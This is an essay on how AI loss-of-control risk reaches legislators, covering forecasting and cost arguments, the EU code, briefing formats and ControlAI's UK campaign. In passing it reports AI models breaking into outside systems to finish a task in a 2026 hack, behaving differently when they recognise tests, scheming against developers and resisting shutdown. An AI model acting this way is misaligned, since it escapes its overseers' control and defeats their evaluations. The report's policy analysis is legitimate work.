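Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that no one could detect such a bias from forecasters' records. Their figures come from comparing overall scores on different sets of questions. If we looked only at the questions on which the second forecaster said 1%, the events would turn out to have happened about half as often as predicted, and about 2,000 such questions would be enough to show it. But nobody has 2,000 past AI catastrophes and near misses to check, and skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over.

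The size of the loss is also open to dispute. If the disaster cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the rule would be worth its cost at any chance above 0.004%. If the disaster meant extinction, and we counted everyone who might otherwise have lived, almost any chance would justify almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

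A reader of their essay added that policymakers need to know how much a rule would change the risk, which can't be learned from a forecast of disaster alone. Companies already try to make their products controllable, so what would happen without the rule is unclear. If the rule cut the chance of disaster by 5% instead of 50%, the break-even point would rise from 0.4% to 4%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, for the sake of legitimacy, a democratic government should be able to explain why it limits people's freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor explanation. They would accept policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible, but they oppose restricting AI development.

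These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but legislators still have to vote. Anyone who rejects the rule in the example because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 0.4%, whether or not they write the figure down. Another reader pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities also make forecasters accountable, since others can check who was right about AI progress.

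### Paying for information

A cheap rule that reveals which estimate is right can be worth adopting when the expensive rule is not. Suppose a legislator thinks it 99% likely that the yearly chance of disaster is 0.01%, and 1% likely that it is 10%. Her overall estimate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.11%,

so she rejects the $2 billion rule. Now suppose a reporting rule costs $50 million a year and would soon show which figure is right. If the low figure is right, she has wasted $50 million. If the high figure is right, she can adopt the expensive rule and gain $48 billion a year. A 1% chance of that is worth $480 million a year, almost ten times what the reports cost.

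A colleague who gives the high figure a 10% chance would adopt the expensive rule immediately. The reports would be worth even more to him, about $1.8 billion a year, because he could repeal the rule if they showed that the low figure was right. People who disagree about restrictions can therefore agree that reporting is worthwhile.

They would learn much less by simply waiting. Even if the chance of disaster were 10% a year, there would be a 35% chance of going ten years without one.

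The calculation assumes that the reports are informative. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the right figure, they would be worth $48 million a year to the first legislator, slightly less than they cost. They would be worth nothing if companies could leave out the important incidents. California's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face hack, which was probably the most informative incident of 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure", which could be very useful or of little use, depending on the details of the reporting rule.

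Company reports also can't supply every kind of evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants. One governance researcher said that "we have such little evidence on the effects on people". Another said that the studies AI policy needs do not exist yet.

Researchers in every discipline valued such work more than they practised it. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee had to drop a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Computer scientists and other technical researchers valued human studies less than social scientists did. The interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in this research than most of their colleagues.

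Most of this missing evidence concerns present harms, such as people relying on AI emotionally or losing skills. Experiments could also provide evidence about loss of control by measuring how often people supervising an AI agent notice that it is doing something wrong, though no experiment can observe an extinction. Governments will not get this kind of evidence just by waiting, because someone has to pay for the studies.

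### Precaution in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice asks companies to act on incomplete evidence. In a recital to the European Commission's safety chapter, signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly when scientific data don't yet allow a risk to be fully assessed. The principle holds that a lack of full proof doesn't justify postponing protection. When companies identify risks, they should therefore consider where current trends in research and adoption are leading, and they can't dismiss a risk merely because today's model is too weak to cause it.

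Another recital requires the effort to be proportionate to the risk, which is difficult when the size of the risk is unknown. Neither recital specifies how much evidence is enough.

The code is more concrete about forecasts. Each company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached, and to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may use probabilities and combine its forecasts with those of other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, because these can soon be checked against what happens. The forecasts the code requires can be checked in the same way, although the companies define the tiers themselves.

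### What changed in 2026

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu of California said that frontier models "freaked him out", and he called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he had become doubtful. He told POLITICO for *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) that fear was not enough to legislate on: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

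Lieu was asking for a specific threat, which is a much lower standard than proof or a reliable probability. Omohundro's chess robot, which might break into other computers to win, met that standard.

After two of OpenAI's models did much the same in the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and his office said the danger was "no longer theoretical". In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote that the model had no malice and "was just trying to finish its homework", which he thought should scare people more. This is Omohundro's argument in plain language. Lieu added that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models exploited vulnerabilities in outside systems during testing.

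Bengio and colleagues had written in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The hack does not clearly contradict them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of loss of control, but that its immediate consequences were limited. The hack meets the loose definition of the term but not the strict one that Bengio and colleagues use, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

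Nevertheless, one part of the theory, the break-in, has now been observed in the hack. The claims that a capable model will resist being switched off and will hide a long-term goal still rest on theory and laboratory tests. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype about the hack is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

How much the hack should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it was if the pessimists are right than if they are wrong. Suppose the legislator who gave the high estimate a 1% chance of being correct thinks such a hack is five times as likely if that estimate is correct. Her 1% then becomes about 5%, her overall estimate of the yearly chance rises from 0.11% to 0.49%, and the $2 billion rule is now worth adopting. If she thinks the hack is only twice as likely, her overall estimate rises to 0.21% and she still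 votes against the rule.

In June the Commerce Department decided that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. It had no law designed for the purpose, so it used an export control directive, and the models went offline. Lieu drew a further lesson from this, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His bill would set out graduated responses in advance, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, so Congress could agree on the procedure without first agreeing on how likely an emergency is.

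## Which ways of explaining AI risk reach policymakers?

People who brief policymakers on AI risk use analogies (such as Representative Lieu's about homework), definitions, true stories, scenarios, demonstrations, games, graphs and written briefs. Researchers have tested only a few of these methods on legislators. The main experiment about AI measured whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar, not whether they changed their minds.

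### How the methods work and how they fail

A plain definition is the quickest way to explain a risk. "People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system" takes five seconds to read, and a lawyer can start drafting from it. Confusion usually comes from everyday words that also have a technical meaning. Pi and colleagues, who held a workshop in Britain with 13 researchers, regulators and people from civil society and industry, warn about "memory", "intelligence", "reasoning" and "agency". A chatbot's memory, for example, is often a set of notes that software adds to each new conversation, while the model stays the same. An official who imagines human memory may think that erasing someone's details means retraining the model, when deleting a line of the notes may be enough. "Agent" can also confuse lawyers, who use the word for someone who acts on another person's behalf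 and owes that person duties, because an AI agent has no duties to anyone.

Human-like language can also hide the people responsible, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of its risks. "The AI went rogue" and "OpenAI ran its models in an environment they could break out of" describe the same hack, but only the second makes a reader ask about the company's precautions. A good explanation of the hack needs to cover both those precautions and why the models had a reason to break out, which the second wording omits.

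Analogies let officials apply what they know about something else, and they often suggest a policy. In 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks of nuclear weapons will probably think of treaties and inspectors. But inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, while anyone who steals a trained model can copy it as often as they like. Lieu's comparison also has a weakness, because a teacher can punish a child who cheats, so the hack may sound like a matter of discipline.

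A true story gives an official a person and a sequence of events to remember. A common example is Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition software. But a single case doesn't show how often something happens, and it can make the problem look like a series of individual misfortunes. Migineishvili and colleagues found that US state committees already tended to treat AI's harms as individual rather than systemic. For example, the committees reduced the problem of biased algorithms to one of requiring a risk assessment for each model.

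It also matters whose story it is. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes randomised trials of emails to legislators on subjects other than AI. Legislators clicked more when senders told their own story, while second-hand stories may have seemed inauthentic. This is a problem for anyone explaining loss of control over AI, because hardly anyone has experienced it. Hugging Face's staff are among the few who could tell such a story first-hand.

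Some writers use fictional scenarios to explain AI risk. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary AI company as its models take over AI research, and in one of its two endings humanity goes extinct. A scenario makes a chain of causes easy to follow, but each added detail can make it seem more likely while making it less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that the vivid thought experiments of Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make existential risk easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show "where the greatest risk lies".

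A scenario about an imaginary company can also feel remote. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool meant to make distant policy risks feel close. People use it to write a scenario about their own lives with an AI. Each experiment compared the tool with only one ready-made story, so a better story might have worked just as well. The tool's designers warn that people can steer the scenario until it stops making sense, and that a personal story may distract from the political question.

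A live demonstration lets policymakers see for themselves what AI can do. The nonprofit CivAI has demonstrated AI's dangers to staff at the US standards agency NIST and to a group of lawmakers from several states, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. But a demonstration can only show what today's systems do, so it works better for fraud or fake media than for a model that hides a long-term goal. The audience also rarely learns how many attempts failed in rehearsal.

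In tabletop exercises, officials make the decisions themselves. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. A player who pauses for safety tests may watch a rival pull ahead, and learns about the problem of competition faster this way than from a page of text. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by the game's three lead facilitators, describes nearly four years of games. The facilitators want decision-makers to learn that AI could destabilise societies well before it is radically transformative, and that very few actors can steer its development, partly because the latest models need so much computing power. These lessons may be sound, but because the game is designed as a race, players will learn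 to see AI development that way whether or not the rules are realistic.

A simpler problem with graphs of AI progress is that people are bad at imagining repeated doubling. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on mobilising the public, lists this bias among the reasons warnings of extinction fail to engage people. Suppose a score rises from 1 to 2 in six months. Someone who expects it to keep gaining one point every six months will predict a score of 7 after three years, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 64. For convenience, analysts often plot such data on a scale where each step up means a tenfold increase. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, which makes explosive growth look calm to other readers. A smooth line also hides how uncertain the measurement is, which would have mattered a great deal for METR's study of Anthropic.

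Most advocates combine several methods. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, for example, provides four pages to leave behind after meetings with congressional offices in Washington. They contain the 2023 statement on extinction, quotes from chief executives, polling, recent milestones, cases of AI misbehaving and a policy proposal based on existing national security powers. Torres also provides a separate one-page crib sheet for the speaker.

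Officials also increasingly turn to AI itself. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. The question was about topics in general, but some respondents have presumably asked a chatbot about AI regulation, and the companies that make the chatbots would have to follow the rules.

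### One finding for three readers

Researchers have found that some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. Here is how an adviser might write that up for another researcher, with invented figures:

In 1,000 runs, the model took the forbidden action 2% of the time when its written reasoning mentioned a test and 9% of the time when it didn't. The scenarios also differed in difficulty, so recognising the test may not explain the whole gap.

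A researcher can argue with this, which is its main strength. It leaves out what anyone should do, and whether 9% is alarming. A minister needs something else:

> Some AI models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, so a model that passes may be less safe than it looks. Test results alone are not enough reason to approve a model.

This version leaves out the figures and the doubt about the cause. "Behave better when they recognise a test" also sounds like deliberate deceit, which the experiment did not show. The result came from some runs of one model, but this version attributes it to "some models".

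The drafter of a law needs a duty:

> A developer must take reasonable steps to make its evaluations resemble ordinary use. It must record any evidence that a model recognised an evaluation, and report how the model's behaviour then differed.

This version omits the reason for the rule, so an inspector may not know which differences matter. It also depends on models leaving evidence when they recognise a test. A developer that doesn't look for this evidence will have nothing to record, and models that solve problems without visible reasoning may leave none. The clause leaves out Cohen and colleagues' point that making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous.

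All three versions lack the number that would help the minister most, which is how much weaker a pass becomes as evidence of safety when models can recognise the test. Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous and the safe ones always pass. If the test catches nine of the ten, 91 models pass and one of those is dangerous. If six of the ten pass because they recognise the test, 96 models pass and six of those are dangerous. The chance that a model with a pass is dangerous rises from 1 in 91 to 1 in 16. Nobody can supply the real figures yet, but the example shows that a pass can become much weaker evidence of safety even when most of the models that pass are still safe.

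### What makes legislators click

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, used a field experiment to test advocates' common assumption that a technical subject calls for technical information. In late 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, the two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned six versions of the email, which contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each type had one version about economic and international competition and another about ethics and social effects. One story was about the arrest of Robert Williams.

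Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who clicked to register for a webinar that December or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They consider this difference small enough to call the two equally effective. The economic and ethical versions also did equally well, among both Republicans and Democrats.

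These are relative increases, and the published abstract doesn't give the share of control offices that engaged. If that share was 5%, then out of every 1,000 offices sent each email, 50 would engage with the control email, 64 with the expert information and 67 with the story. If it was 20%, the numbers would be 200, 256 and 268. An advocate would want to know the actual share before deciding whether to spend a month on such emails.

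Clicks are also weak evidence of persuasion, because an aide may have clicked, the legislator may have disagreed with everything on the page, and no one measured beliefs or votes. The experiment does show that stories are no worse than facts at getting a busy office to click. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, so emails mostly reach offices that already have other sources of information. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more responsive. There are fewer such states now, and legislators have heard far more about AI since 2021, so both effects may have shrunk.

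Stories don't always do as well as numbers. For *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed party candidates about four weeks before an election and offered them a report on climate change or public schools. The email highlighted statistics on the problem, public concern about it, news stories or the attention rival parties were giving it. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. Participants in the workshop by Pi and colleagues also thought policymakers prefer numbers, though one of them found that adding anecdotes made the evidence more compelling. The email results are compatible with those of the experiment that used an account of one person's arrest, because a news story about schools differs from such an account, and candidates before an election have their own reasons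 to care about public opinion.

### What a briefing can change

The best evidence that an explanation can change what legislators do comes from bills about military veterans. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working for the veterans caucus of an unnamed US state legislature. He prepared a one-page report on each of 16 bills, including one that would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarships. For each of 76 legislators, he picked four bills at random and explained them in person, covering the problem, the cost and the change to the law. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Every legislator he approached agreed to a meeting.

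Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on (41 of 304) and 8.1% of the others (74 of 912), a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). In the podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022), he said that talking to 20 legislators convinced one to cosponsor a bill. That rate is for a single bill, and each conversation covered four, so he gained roughly one extra cosponsorship for every five conversations of about 15 minutes each, which seems like little effort by the standards of lobbying.

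The content of the briefings probably mattered, not just the reminder that the bills existed. Zelizer found that the effect was about the same for bills that reached a floor debate (5.8 points), which everyone would have heard of anyway, as for the rest (5.2).

Zelizer found that briefing legislators on a bill mostly persuaded those already inclined to agree. Among legislators with an average record of supporting the sponsor's other bills, briefed ones were about twice as likely to cosponsor as unbriefed ones (10.7% against 5.1%). Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, briefing made no detectable difference. The information helped legislators act on views they already held, which Zelizer notes can make a legislature more polarised.

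Zelizer's briefing on one of the bills pointed out a serious drafting error. The sponsor then corrected the bill, and 93% of unbriefed legislators voted for it, but support among briefed legislators was about 17 points lower. Zelizer takes this as a reassuring sign that legislators care whether a bill is well made. It could equally mean that a warning still influences legislators after the problem has been fixed, which would matter for AI, where briefings go out of date within months. Both interpretations are tentative because they rest on a single bill that Zelizer singled out after seeing the results.

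Briefings can also influence legislators who didn't attend them. Legislators in that state shared offices, so when Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he also looked at the officemates of those he had briefed. Pooling the two years, he estimated that the effect on officemates was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislators he briefed. Christian Fong, who appears in the same episode by Grossmann, found something similar in Congress. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills voted with that member about four more times over the session. Legislators seem to rely on the expertise of colleagues they trust, so someone explaining AI risk may do better to brief one respected member thoroughly than to email every member.

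Veterans' bills are an easy case, though. Almost everyone wants to help veterans, and none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists in that state represented them, so Zelizer had little competition. In contrast, OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and a legislator briefed on AI risk will often hear the industry's reply the same week. Zelizer also took no position on the bills, while groups such as ControlAI, which meets lawmakers to warn them about extinction, want the lawmakers' support.

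### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of AI safety theory often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 members of the public. Two took place in the United States, and one in both the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in content but not in style.

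Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they still considered present harms more likely. The results on whether it distracted them from present harms were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

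Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% level, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the 0.42-point drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). They conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. That is a fair conclusion, although another experiment with results like their second would make it harder to defend.

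*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that people can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings at once, so the study leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present risks. The state committees' reports give some reason to doubt that it does, since concern about extinction had clearly not displaced concern about present risks there.

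Newer tests suggest putting present harms first. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of arguments for safety rules worked with all four groups. The sequence begins with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face hack as an emerging problem, and only then to future catastrophes. CFG similarly argues that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs.

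This focus group test had no control group, so it can't show whether the order of the arguments made any difference. Field's small reading experiment found no clear difference between very different texts. The sequence may also have a drawback, because an official who hears about data centres and jobs before loss of control may support a law that covers only data centres and jobs.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that describing AI's environmental effects differently changed public support for regulation, while who delivered the message mattered little. The speaker may matter more with legislators than with the public, because legislators rely heavily on colleagues they trust.

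### When an issue acquires a party

Framing matters partly because legislators can infer from it which side they are supposed to be on. AI was not yet a partisan issue when Schiff and Schiff sent their emails. 129 state legislators answered their follow-up survey, about 2% of those contacted. With Robin Jacobson, they also studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, explains that both parties could agree at first because nobody owned the issue, lobbying was disorganised, and legislators of both parties deferred to academics.

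They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who gets involved, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of. An advocate can influence the last through what they call "subsystem shopping". For example, a worry about unfair algorithms could enter a legislature as an insurance bill, where the parties may bargain over details, or as a civil rights bill, where they have long-standing positions. By the time they wrote, AI had become part of policy areas already associated with one party or the other, and earlier agreement on mild measures had given way to disputes over stricter ones.

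Advocates of rules on loss of control seem to be presenting the risk as a national security issue. Torres's brief relies on existing national security powers, and the AI Kill Switch Act gives the main role to the Department of Homeland Security. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that after the summer's cyber incidents, lawmakers in both parties floated proposals amid concern about developers losing control of their models. This framing can attract Republicans who dislike regulation in general. It fits break-ins well, but is less suited to cases where people passively cede control without any attack.

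In the survey experiment *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), left-leaning and right-leaning respondents differed only modestly over whether governments should regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves. Respondents' views of how risky AI is mattered much more than their political leaning to whether they preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. If legislators resemble their voters in this, explaining the risk well may matter more than tailoring the message to a party.

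Public pressure can influence legislators indirectly, but perhaps not on every topic. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public tweets about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2021. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to do so too. But only public discussion of the economy influenced which aspects of AI Congress talked about, while discussion of ethical concerns did not. Tweets from that period contained little about loss of control, so the study can't show whether Congress would respond to public concern about it.

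### Briefs written for a decision

The Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, thinks much of the AI safety field gives officials reviews of technical risks when they need something to recommend. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. In February 2026 the centre opened a competition to try another format. Entrants chose one of five forecasts supplied by the centre, on AI agents, jobs in finance and IT, a possible AI market crash, autonomous weapons and biological threats, and used a four-page template to write advice to a minister.

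The Swift Centre asked for up to three options, with the risks, costs and means of carrying out each, and a recommendation. It received 29 submissions, which judges from Britain and the United States graded. Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* presents the results and sets out eight stages of a decision in central government:

1. Someone identifies an issue.
2. Researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it through reports and events.
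3. Officials start to monitor it.
4. Officials alert senior leaders.
5. Leaders respond, for example by ignoring the issue or asking for options.
6. Officials write up options and a recommendation.
7. The leader decides.
8. Officials carry out the decision by drafting a law, preparing a budget case or starting a consultation.

The post, written by a man who has run AI policy workshops, claims that most AI safety work serves only the first two stages. He says he has been "incredibly successful" by going directly to the sixth or even the eighth with finished advice or a draft law. An idea loses something each time it passes from one person to another, and a finished document skips several of those steps.

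This is plausible, but it rests on his experience. He doesn't count how much work serves each stage, describe the successes or report that any submission has affected a decision. Participants in the workshop by Pi and colleagues had nearly the opposite impression. They attributed the field's influence on governments to practical proposals that fit into existing rules, such as adding a test to an evaluation that regulators already require. Both views could be right if only a few organisations do the practical work. Anthropic's draft bill is a recent example of work at the eighth stage.

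Researchers could test the format with a randomised trial, giving some officials a four-page brief and others a conventional report on the same risk. Months later, they could check which document's options had appeared in advice to ministers. Zelizer's study shows that legislators will sometimes permit this kind of experiment.

The format has its own risks. A minister who sees three options may not ask about a fourth, and four pages leave little room to explain how uncertain the forecast is. The format can also be used to argue for any goal. One of the four submissions that the Swift Centre highlights argues for building up a national capability to carry out cyberattacks with AI, which many safety researchers would say adds to the risk.

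Format may not matter most. The author himself observes that Britain's Centre for Policy Studies has published the same type of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government. If access explains that much, a well-written brief from a stranger may have less influence than a mediocre one from someone the minister already knows.

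## What has briefing lawmakers in person achieved?

The best-documented attempt to explain loss of control to lawmakers in person is a British campaign by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement. Its supporters have held debates and proposed an amendment and a bill, but there is no sign that either has become law. Almost all the figures come from the campaign or people close to it.

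### What happens in a briefing

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes briefing more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By early 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings.

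At first she looked for lawmakers interested in AI. This was slow, so she began emailing people she had no connection with and kept following up. By her estimate, 80 to 85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had perhaps used ChatGPT for help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, who work mostly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Few offices therefore have anyone with time to read about AI.

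A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens by showing the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories, and waits while the lawmaker reads the names ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). If she began by saying herself that AI poses an extinction risk, she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. She then explains why the signatories are worried. She says AI is "grown, not built", because developers train it, and they understand little of how the result works. She describes an experiment in which models schemed against their developers, and points out that makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before people use them. She also brings polling and press cuttings, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and ends by asking the lawmaker for a signature.

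Many lawmakers were surprised that models can deceive their users or resist shutdown without an engineer programming them to. One objected that a company's board was sure to stop a dangerous project, since "that is what boards are for", and a staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

Some lawmakers suspect that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, give the same warning. This addresses the suspicion about motives, but lawmakers still have to trust a list of worried experts, which doesn't show how many experts aren't worried.

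One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could actually do, saying they might otherwise go home "very aware" and still not know. Although backbenchers can't stop an AI company, they can question a minister, ask for a debate or table an amendment. García Martínez now brings up such steps earlier in meetings.

### Signing a statement about extinction

Before the campaign began, several staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". A third of the lawmakers in the first round of briefings signed it, and by February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters.

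The staffers were wrong, although the statement is milder than the story suggests. Its first sentence describes what Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said about extinction, so a signatory can accept it without agreeing with them. The second half is a call for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, which a Labour MP could sign just because they support their party's policy. The boldest claim is that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The statement doesn't mention a ban. A signature therefore shows that a lawmaker is willing to be publicly associated with talk of extinction, but it is weak evidence that they expect extinction or want to prohibit anything.

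### What the Lords did with the arguments

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, from Labour, also thanked ControlAI when he opened a debate three weeks later on an international moratorium on superintelligence.

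The campaign's talking points are easy to recognise in the speeches. Baroness Foster told the first debate that developers grow AI systems instead of building them piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "maybe" we understand 3% of how they work. García Martínez had recommended both lines as memorable. In the second debate, which Parallel Parliament (2026) also reproduces, Lord Strasburger said that a superintelligent system might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it reach its goals. He correctly described instrumental convergence, which concerns a risk that none of the 18 US state reports mentioned.

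Some of the detail got lost. In his speech, Lord Clement-Jones presented Amodei's offhand guess on a podcast as an admission that we understand "only 3%", which made it sound like a measurement. The Bishop of Hereford attributed self-preserving behaviour to "early experimental examples of super AI", though the experiments used existing models that were far from superintelligent.

About half of the ten members who spoke before the minister in the second debate doubted that a moratorium was desirable or feasible. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to people at the AI Security Institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham worried that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the technology first. Baroness Neville-Jones liked the idea but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president.

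The minister did not offer a moratorium and said the UK was committed to a "context-based regulatory approach", in which existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use. In September Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats the January wording almost word for word.

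### From speeches to bills

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would have let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) covers emergencies in which an AI system helps to compromise important networks, whether or not it acts autonomously. The House had not considered the amendment by 3 June, and amendments rarely pass without government support. On 16 June, MPs debated the bill and rejected another amendment, on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

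Sobel introduced a far more ambitious bill on 8 September, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI wrote the bill and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

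| Kind of result | What happened in the UK | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 125 on the campaign statement by May 2026; more than 70 on the September letter | None |
| Speeches | Two Lords debates in January 2026 | None |
| Proposed law | The shutdown amendment and the bill to ban superintelligence | None unless Parliament passes them |
| Enacted law | None known | None |

Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, previewed a debate on 19 November as the first on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber. MPs had already discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, their second debating room (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

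ControlAI has also used this method in Canada, where its one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Andrea (2026), who works for ControlAI, credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Of the seven witnesses he names, two worked for ControlAI and three for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Life Institute, which also warn about superintelligence. Such hearings put these warnings on the official record, but test them only if sceptics also testify.

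### How much did the briefings cause?

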